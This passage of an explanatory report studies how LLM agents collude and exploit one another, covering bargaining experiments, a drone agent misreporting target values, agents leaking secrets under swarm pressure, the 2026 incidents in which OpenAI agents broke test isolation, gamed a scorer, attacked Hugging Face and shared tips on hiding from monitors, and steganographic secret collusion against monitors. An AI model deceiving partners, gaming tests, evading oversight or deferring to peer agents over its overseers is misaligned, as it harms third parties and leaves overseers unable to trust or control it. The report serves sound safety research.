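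In the six two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee concludes that regulators who punish the firm whose agent raised the price may punish one that gained little, and that the firm that gained most may never have raised its price.

The unequal pairs in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues had the same problem. The table shows estimates of what the two sellers earned, based on the prices from one typical run of each kind. Each would have earned 22.3 under competition.

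| Seller with the lower price | Its profit | Seller with the higher price | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 34.3 | Smaller model | 30.0 |
| Sees its rival's prices | 27.7 | Can't see its rival's prices | 24.8 |
| Impatient | 29.8 | Patient | 26.4 |

The pair with unequal information is the clearest case of exploitation. The better-informed agent noticed that its rival always charged 1.60, wrote that it could win customers by charging slightly less, and settled at 1.55. Its rival couldn't see that anyone was undercutting it. The larger model likewise waited until the smaller one had settled into a narrow range of prices, then priced just below that range. The impatient agent earned more because its instructions made it unwilling to hold back, much as a stubborn negotiator can get a better deal from a reasonable one. It had no advantage in skill or information.

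Each of the weaker members still earned more than it would have under competition, so the buyers were the main victims. A weaker member therefore has reason to stay in the coalition, though it also has reason to object to earning less than its partner. In principle, this inequality should help Drexler's approach, because the members with the smallest shares would lose the least by exposing the others. But the agents in these experiments rarely acted on their smaller shares. Gemini sellers mostly let others undercut them for the rest of the run, and the uninformed seller didn't know it was at a disadvantage.

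## How stronger agents exploit weaker ones

A better-informed seller in a price cartel can earn more than its partner. An agent can gain in the same way without a cartel, at the expense of the other party to a deal. Most of the evidence comes from bargaining, where researchers can easily measure what each side got.

### Dividing the surplus

A seller has a lowest price it would accept, and a buyer has a highest price it would pay. If the buyer's limit is above the seller's, the prices between them form the bargaining range, and both sides gain from a deal at any price inside it. The width of the range is the surplus they have to divide. If the seller's limit is c, the buyer's limit is m and they agree on a price p, the seller's share of the surplus is

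(p − c) / (m − c),

and the buyer gets the rest.

In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), LLM agents bargained over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. A price of 50 splits the surplus equally, and a price of 55 gives the seller 75% of it. A buyer who pays 55 is still better off than without a deal, so an unequal split doesn't prove exploitation. A better test is whether the same buyer would have paid less with a more skilful agent or better information.

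Patience can produce an unequal split between equally skilled players. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two players who take turns making offers while delay makes a deal less valuable. If the player who makes the first offer has the discount factor δ₁ and the other has δ₂, the first player's share is

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

With both factors at 0.9, the first player gets 53%. If the other player's factor falls to 0.8, the first player gets 71%, because the other player loses more by waiting.

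### Extortion in a repeated game

If two agents meet many times, one can force an unequal split by how it responds to the other's moves. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*. In each round, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0.

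The extortioner chooses its next move at random, with probabilities that depend only on the previous round. The table shows one such strategy. The fourth column gives the change from the extortioner's last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In the last column, x is the extortioner's score and y is the opponent's.

| Previous round | Scores (x, y) | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) |
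|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the changes in the fourth column must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. Each number in the last column is 26 times the change beside it, so the last column must average zero too. The average scores therefore satisfy

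x − 1 = 3(y − 1).

However the opponent plays, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection score is three times the opponent's. This holds even if the opponent has a longer memory. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives it about 1.91 per round and the extortioner about 3.73. If both always cooperated, each would score 3. An opponent that tries small changes and keeps those that raise its score will tend to drift towards full cooperation without noticing that it is being extorted.

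An opponent that understands the scheme can refuse by always defecting. Both scores then fall to 1, a loss of 0.91 per round for the opponent and 2.73 for the extortioner. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. The extortioner has more to lose, so it may give in first. But if the extortioner is a program whose owner has fixed its strategy in advance, refusal can't change that strategy. The weaker agent then has to choose between accepting the scheme and scoring 1.91, or refusing and scoring 1.

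Most negotiation experiments with LLM agents cover one sale at a time, which leaves little room for this kind of extortion. They test simpler advantages, such as making better offers.

### A marketplace with stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such advantages with real people and real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person had $100 to spend and was represented by a Claude agent. The agents advertised items, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting their owners. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then met to exchange the goods.

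Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants didn't know this until they had answered a survey. Since the same people offered the same things in every market, Anthropic could estimate how much the choice of model mattered. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models did equally well.

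| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

These price differences are large for a market where the median item cost $12. By these estimates, an item costs about $5 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

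The agents chose their own trading partners, so Opus may have gained partly by finding more eager buyers and cheaper sellers. Anthropic acknowledges that this could exaggerate the effect of bargaining skill. The person with the weaker agent loses the same amount whether the cause is bargaining skill or the choice of partners.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06, although Anthropic had shown them the results of all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This ranking is weaker evidence than the fairness ratings, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus to reach statistical significance. The survey could easily have missed a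 real preference.

The owners also couldn't make up for a weaker model by asking it to bargain harder. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they also set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained nearly all of the gain. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less than others. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

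### Where the advantage comes from

Ríos and colleagues found similar gaps when they had six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic bargain against each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both a buyer and a seller, while GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. But the ranking of models depended on the role, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the best sellers but clearly weaker as a buyer. Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini also played a game in which one agent proposes how to divide a pot and neither gets anything unless they agree. As the proposer, Gemini kept most of the pot, an average of 83.35 units.

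Part of the advantage may come from the opening offer. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the first price strongly predicted the final one, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers tended to open at 50 or another multiple of five, whatever the item had cost them. Suppose a seller will accept no less than 40 and the buyer will pay no more than 80. If the seller opens at 50, it can get at most 25% of the 40 between those limits, and the buyer can get the other 75% by accepting.

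In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied consumer purchases in which agents negotiated for both the buyer and the seller. Ríos and colleagues report that people who relied on less capable models were systematically disadvantaged. Some agents also spent more than their user's budget, and some pairs failed to reach a deal that would have benefited both. A user can suffer such losses even when the other agent isn't trying to exploit anyone.

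### When the model's maker matters more

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) dispute the idea that a better model reliably gets a better price. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer that knew how much demand to expect and a seller that didn't had to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

Capability mainly affected how much the two sides gained in total. The most capable models achieved 98.9% of the possible gains and the least capable 91.0%. The least capable also accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable. A weak agent can therefore lose money even when it negotiates with an equally weak one.

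The split of the surplus depended heavily on which company made the models. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Both sides used the same model, so these figures reflect a tendency to favour one role. That tendency became a disadvantage when models from different companies bargained with each other. Qwen's best model kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, while Gemini kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer.

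Liang and Xu then compared how much a model's maker and its capability affect the split. The split changed by 7 to 18 percentage points when the best models of two companies swapped roles, and by about 17 when a stronger and a weaker model from one company did. So a model's maker can matter as much as its capability. But they tested only three models per company, and the buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91% among the Qwen models alone, so a company's name only roughly predicts how its next model will bargain.

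This is consistent with Project Deal, which compared two models from one company. In the supply-chain test, too, a company's more capable model tended to do better than its weaker one. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, for example, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus, while a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%.

Patience had a much larger effect than either. The discount factors in the agents' instructions explained 90% of the variation in how they divided the surplus, as we would expect from Rubinstein's theory. That percentage depends on how widely the researchers varied patience, so it may be different in a real market. Still, a firm can tell its agent to act patiently even if delay is expensive for the firm, and this may improve its terms more than buying a better model. The employees in Project Deal gained nothing from asking for aggressive tactics, but they gave only a general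 instruction about style, whereas the agents in the supply-chain test had exact discount factors that both sides knew.

### What extra information is worth

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a supplier agent could exploit knowledge of a purchaser agent's position. The two had up to ten rounds to agree on a price. In one condition, the supplier had no extra information. In another, it had a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry. In the third, it had confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, and it also knew the most the purchaser would pay.

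The supplier's share of the surplus was highest when it knew the most the purchaser would pay, at 56% in one setting and 68% in another. In the first setting, production cost 40 and the purchaser would pay up to 120, so a 56% share means a price of about 85, compared with 80 for an even split. In the second, production cost 70 and the purchaser would pay up to 150, so a 68% share means a price of about 124, compared with 110 for an even split. Even with this knowledge, the supplier still failed to capture 32% to 44% of the surplus.

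More information didn't always help the supplier. A vague hint slightly reduced its share in the first setting, and in the second, the agents almost never agreed when the supplier knew that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative. The test was very small, apparently with three runs per condition, and the researchers couldn't match their records of which runs ended in agreement to the conditions. The results show that exploitation is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is.

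Another test by Huang and colleagues gives a clearer example, because one agent could mislead the other. Two drones explored a grid. The first knew the value of every target and reported the values to the second, which then chose where to go. Both drones had to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. In one round, the first drone reported the target worth 2 as worth 0, and the target worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone took the target worth 1 and left the better one for its partner. The team scored 3, the same as it would have with an honest report, but the lie gave the first drone the larger share.

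False reports appeared in all eight runs, and 72 of the 128 reported values were wrong. Some false reports had no obvious use, such as reporting a hazard worth −1 as a target worth 1, so some may have been mistakes. But the most common false report swapped values of 1 and 2, which is what a drone would do to keep the best targets without hurting the team.

Bargaining agents often fail to profit from what they know about each other. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. The agents valued these terms differently, so a seller that learns its buyer cares a great deal about colour should agree to the colour the buyer wants in return for a higher price.

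The researchers gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities. They scored each deal from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal outcome). Each row of the table shows the average scores and the share of failed negotiations, out of 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
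| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer benefited. There is no sign that the seller gained anything, and its small loss could be due to chance. Informed agents seem to have understood the information, since they usually named the other side's priorities correctly in their written reasoning. Sellers used this knowledge to please the buyer. They gave up the model or interior they preferred, and the average final price was within $1,000 of the average in deals where the buyer had given way.

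Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by making agents write down, before each offer, what they would concede and what they wanted in return. Informed agents then failed to agree more often, and their deals were no more efficient. Both sides ran on Qwen3-235B, and repeating the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may be better at using what they know.

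A weaker agent can have the same difficulty when it receives information that should protect it. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), a seller offered a used car for $12,600, knowing that its failing transmission would cost about $6,000 to repair. The seller had instructions to hide the fault. In some trials, another model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer whenever the seller concealed something.

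The warnings helped, but many buyers bought the car anyway. Against a seller with 235 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size, buyers with 27 billion walked away in 8% of trials without warnings and 41% with them. Even the smallest buyers, with 2 billion parameters, walked away less than half the time after warnings. When the buyer was as large as the seller, only about 13% of trials ended in a bad deal. In many of the sales that followed a warning, the buyer also paid well above a fair price for a car with that fault. The researchers told the seller to hide the fault, so this experiment measures how well buyers resist deception and can't show how often sellers would choose to deceive.

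### Several agents against one

A group can pressure an agent in ways that no single member could. The company AE Studio tested this with nine coding agents, each running on a different model. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* reports that each agent had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping a token (a kind of password) secret. A forum of 24 other agents had the solution, but an agent could get in only by posting its token and running an installation script from an unknown source.

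In 181 trials with this forum, agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. Agents were more likely to run the script when the researchers told them that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed (34%, compared with 19% without the threat).

HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 gave away most of the secrets. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, though this is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The other models tested were GLM-5.3-Flash, GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Luna, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

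TechRadar links the leaks to price. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $1.20 per million output tokens, GLM-5.3 $4.40 and GPT-6.1-Sol $10, but three models are too few to establish a link. The two that leaked most also have open weights, and Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, thinks such models are harder to control.

Few agents told their users what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that gave up the token to join the forum, 8 mentioned it unprompted and all 43 admitted it when asked. Agents disclosed the script unprompted in 15 of 117 cases, and in 109 when asked. The totals of 43 and 117 are higher than 15% and 24% of 181, so they must include other trials.

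The forum of 24 agents demanded the token and the script in return for help. A single agent making the same demand might have done just as well, so the comparison with an ordinary forum doesn't show that the number of agents made the difference. *SwarmLeak* (2026) isolates the effect of number by comparing one attacker with four. The attackers tried to extract private information from another agent, using seven strategies in 24 scenarios. The four could confer in private, and an overseer chose which of them spoke next.

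Having more attackers didn't always help. When both the attackers and their target ran on GLM 5.2, a lone attacker scored 64.3 on one of the study's measures, while the group of four scored 46.4. Against Muse Glimmer 30B, the scores were 9.5 and 10.1. The target model mattered much more, since the group's score ranged from 10.1 to 99.4 across the five models it attacked. The AE Studio results may therefore depend more on which models the agents ran on than on how many agents pressured them.

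### Shopping agents and the people behind them

Several parties can also exploit one agent without consulting each other. The online platform and its sellers did this in Affonso's work on the biases of shopping agents. Platforms usually decide the product order, and sellers write the descriptions.

Suppose a shopping agent buys an overpriced product 10% of the time. Moving the product to the top of the list doubles that rate to 20%, and so does a description that appeals to the agent's biases. Doing both raises it to 40%, an increase of 30 percentage points rather than the 20 that the separate effects would add up to. A platform that earns a commission on each sale has reason to promote the products whose descriptions work best, and sellers have reason to improve the descriptions of products near the top.

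This counts as tacit collusion only if the platform and the sellers adjust to each other. If the platform would have ranked the products the same way whatever the sellers wrote, they are exploiting the same weakness independently. The customer overpays in both cases. A shopping agent that negotiates better wouldn't necessarily help, because the platform and the sellers control what it sees before it chooses. Anthropic warns that competing for the attention of AI agents could become a powerful tool that doesn't make people better off.

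## Coordination among AI agents in the incidents of 2026

AE Studio's researchers built the forum on which agents came under pressure to reveal a secret. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic found or made their own meeting places during tests in which they were supposed to work alone. Nobody had designed these situations to study collusion, so they show what agents do when an opportunity arises by accident. The incidents are harder to interpret than experiments because there is no comparison run without the meeting place.

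### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that each require an agent to use a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and tried to isolate them from each other and from the internet. But between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face.

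After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the three work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

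In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first messages between agents to May. An agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in a shared store of software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team saw an agent using the board in late May. Responders came across it again on 27 June after a security alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July, heavy use by agents crashed the store, and the managers in charge of incidents still didn't know about the board or see why it mattered. OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages, but the agents had a new board two days later.

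The main July board began when an agent asked for help after correctly concluding that its exercise was impossible. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises can't be solved in the intended way, which the benchmark's developers hadn't planned. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise, but they held off submitting it. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents could apparently have passed at once, but hundreds of them spent days looking for a way around it.

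The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Wijk and colleagues used a model to classify the reasons for joining that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning during the hour when most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons, and the table shows the main ones.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
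| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, produced these classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail. They noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but the interest in the scorer also appears in the messages on the board.

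### Teams, orders and sacrifices

Some apparent coordination came from copies of a model having the same idea independently. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes on the board, about five hours apart. The second made one because the main list of messages had grown too long, and there is no sign that it had seen the first agent's mailbox. A later agent looked at an existing mailbox and copied it. The investigators could hardly have told which agents had invented the idea and which had copied it without the agents' written reasoning.

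Much of the rest required agents to respond to each other. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the board's founder and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. Agents also adopted rules for objecting to each other's plans. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it.

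These rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. After another agent accidentally impersonated a colleague, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking the signatures. But one agent acted on a signed message without checking its signature.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that might crash their own run but would teach the others about the scorer. Recruiters looked for agents that were running out of budget and pressured those that hesitated. One recruiter told a reluctant volunteer that the volunteer had already seen its flag and would fail anyway, but that its experiment could save hundreds of others. The volunteer wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but decided to keep its promise.

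This group had little need for the threats of punishment that hold a cartel together, because most of the agents were copies of one model and had the same goal, and what one of them learned about the scorer could help them all. Wijk and colleagues saw only a few explicit trades of favours and no agents that used the group's results without contributing.

The attack meets the working definition of collusion. The agents assigned each other work and changed their plans in response to each other. They broke out of the test's isolation and disobeyed the instruction to use only the intended weakness. They harmed Hugging Face by reaching its production systems and downloading four private code repositories, and they harmed OpenAI because it couldn't rely on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' channels as unauthorized. The agents also knew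 that the attack was out of bounds, and one of them noted that "the user only authorizes target server."

The formal definition by Foxabbott and colleagues fits less well, because it requires every member of the coalition to gain. Some volunteers lost their own runs, and by 13 July the group hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. If agents care about a shared aim, a test based only on each member's reward can miss collusion.

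### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

On 4 September 2026, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. The posts carried 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents chose their own names, so the number of agents may have been higher or lower.

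According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ and told each other where to look. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst of edits on another topic at the start of July.

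The agents used the wiki to share test answers and ways around their restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that they also exchanged tips for hiding their behaviour from human monitors, which the agents in the Hugging Face attack rarely thought about.

The collective had to infer much of the background from the posts. It attributes the posts to OpenAI's agents because the agents said they were OpenAI's. It thinks the agents were doing a web research task, but Ars Technica considers a test of hacking ability more likely. One backup page has a title about construction wages, which fits a research task better. Willison presumes that activity stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down, and the sudden drop suggests that someone intervened.

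A spokesperson for OpenAI told Reuters that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so didn't belong in a report on that incident. The spokesperson added that the company had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wasn't satisfied and asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress.

Researchers soon found similar traces on other sites. Reuters reported at least ten more, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and a hobby site about text editors. OpenAI had not publicly explained how or why its agents used such sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported on 10 September that volunteers were still finding more sites.

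Much of the activity on the wiki also counts as collusion. OpenAI had tried to prevent the agents from posting on the internet, and by sharing answers the agents spoiled a test of what each could do alone. They also harmed the wiki's volunteers, who had to clean up. An agent that only copied an answer from a page was cheating, but it didn't need to coordinate with anyone. The agents that made backup pages and told others where to find them were coordinating, because they did so to help others keep using the board.

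### Agents in separate test runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced a related incident on 4 August 2026. Anderson reports that during the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project as part of an attempted attack. Copies of the model also coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories, and used accounts that other agents had created on the code-hosting site GitHub.

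Anderson counts this as collusion because the runs were supposed to be independent. That seems right for agents that left information for others to act on. Using an account that another agent left behind is weaker evidence of collusion, because neither agent has to consider the other. Only the pressure harmed the maintainer, so if one agent applied it without help, the sharing between runs harmed only the testers.

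Anderson considers this incident less serious than the one at OpenAI. It is still important because it shows that the behaviour isn't limited to one company's models.

### Why the agents coordinated

**Training as subagents.** Developers train some agents to carry out tasks assigned by another agent. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training was an important reason its agents deferred to each other. OpenAI's technical report says it trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities. One agent's reasoning fits this explanation well: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

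The research model made up 95% of the attackers, but that doesn't prove this training was the cause, since OpenAI may have launched many more copies of it than of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's training also overlapped with the use of the first message board. It may have learned then that looking for other agents is useful, even if nobody intended to teach it that.

**Reward seeking.** Wanting a good score explains why agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and why so many wanted to know about the scorer. It is less clear why they would risk their own score for others. Often they had little chance of a good score anyway. One agent that agreed to end its run early had a large budget left but reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another agent, which had invented a kind of experiment that informed the group about the scorer, called off its own version because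 it put the risk to its exercise above 20% and the possible benefit below 5%.

Reward seeking can't be the whole explanation, because agents also shared discoveries that were no use in their own exercise, and some wrote that they did so to help their peers.

Some agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. One admitted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent showed that it could get data out of Hugging Face. That success also made the attack look more useful, which may have influenced the agents as much as their peers' participation did.

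Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' example may only have given them an excuse. To measure the effect of that example, researchers could restart an agent from just before it read about the attack and remove the messages that showed others taking part. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

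A few agents resisted, including one that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. But in about 1,300 records of agents' work, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

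OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards and monitoring to find out what the models could do at full strength. It says its product safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The reduced safeguards may explain why nothing stopped the agents sooner, but not why they worked together. Some monitoring was still in place, and the alert in June led staff to the message board, but they let the test continue.

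The impossible exercises and the shared store probably explain how the coordination began, since the first notes in May also came from agents that couldn't finish their task alone. Training in collaboration is the most plausible reason the coordination became so organised, but only a comparison with models that lack such training could confirm this.

### Whether safe agents make a safe group

Anderson argues that safety in each agent often doesn't carry over to the group. One of his examples is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. He cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group. Suppose every agent in a team stops when told to, but is also instructed to take over unfinished work. If a person stops one agent, another will continue its work, even though no agent has disobeyed.

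Similarly, stopping any one agent at OpenAI wouldn't have ended the project. The founder of the main board passed its research on to a successor with a larger budget. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared, a teammate replaced it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of an OpenAI system.

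The incident suggests that a group can turn minor misconduct into serious harm. It doesn't show that safe agents became unsafe together, because many of the agents were already trying to cheat when they met. Anderson also cites a study by Shen and co-authors in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. But Papadopoulos and co-authors found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to limit. Anderson suspects this may be because realistic spread is hard to simulate.

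Whether agents are more capable in groups is also disputed. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably couldn't have reached alone. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated group discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text, but argues that coordination helps more in a real attack, where agents can combine discoveries and act before the defenders respond. Even at OpenAI, the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

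Anderson also expects such groups to develop more ambitious goals than their individual members have, because agents with ambitious goals have the most reason to recruit others, and the groups that survive attempts to stop them will tend to be the most persistent. The OpenAI agents are mixed evidence for this. They rebuilt their message board after OpenAI erased it, but they never aimed for much more than passing their test.

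## Secret collusion and what monitors can detect

The agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely tried to hide, and staff who came across their message board let the test continue. Monitoring is harder when agents disguise what they say to each other. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "secret collusion" for agents that break the rules the system's designer intended and coordinate through a channel hidden inside one that looks innocent. Two agents with a private chat that nobody else can open also escape notice, but they don't need to disguise their messages.

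An agent's objective often combines a main goal, such as raising the value of a portfolio, with conditions on how to reach it, such as not committing fraud. Motwani and colleagues write this as J = g + h, where g is the reward for the goal and h is the reward or penalty attached to the conditions. Suppose honest agents earn g = 5, colluding agents earn g = 10, and getting caught carries a penalty of 8. J is then 5 for honest work, 2 for open collusion and 10 for secret collusion. Training that rewards the goal and penalises only the misconduct somebody notices could be enough to produce secret collusion, even if the agents have no intention to deceive anyone.

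The argument assumes that disguising collusion always works and doesn't reduce the payoff. Ranking honest work above open collusion also requires a large penalty for getting caught. If that penalty were only 3, open collusion would be worth 7, and even agents that couldn't hide their collusion would collude.

### The prisoners and the warden

The standard picture of hidden communication comes from Simmons's *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden will carry letters between them only if he can read every one, and he will stop carrying them at the first sign of a plot. An encrypted letter would give them away, so they have to write letters that look ordinary and still convey the plan. With AI agents, the monitor has the warden's role. Motwani and colleagues distinguish passive monitors, which only read, from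 active ones, which can insert messages or change an agent's internal state.

Cachin later made "looks ordinary" measurable. In his model, as Ghanem (2026) explains in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, a hidden channel is secure if messages with hidden content have nearly the same statistical distribution as innocent ones. Let P(x) be the probability that an innocent agent writes message x, and Q(x) the probability that a colluding agent writes it. The gap between them is

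D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

Suppose innocent agents open half of their messages with a greeting and colluding agents open 60% that way. D is then about 0.03 bits per message. In 100 messages, an innocent agent would write 50 greetings, give or take 5, so 60 is only mildly suspicious. In 1,000 messages it would write 500, give or take 16, so 600 would almost certainly not be chance. But if D is zero, the monitor can only guess, no matter how many messages it reads. Motwani and colleagues point out that generative AI can, in principle, produce text for which D is zero.

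Agents can usually narrow the gap by hiding less information in each message. This only weakly constrains collusion, because some plots need very little information: naming the winner among four bidders takes two bits. In tests, Motwani and colleagues found that 2024 models had a limited ability to communicate secretly, but that this ability grew with general capability.

Cachin's limit applies only to the messages. Agents still have to act on their agreement, so researchers can measure who lost as a result. Some monitors can also read the agents' reasoning or activations.

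### Reading the messages

The simplest monitor is a judge, another LLM that reads the transcript and rates how likely it is that the agents are colluding. A judge needs no special access and can explain its verdict. It should do well at detecting agents that openly discuss price floors, as many of the auction sellers did.

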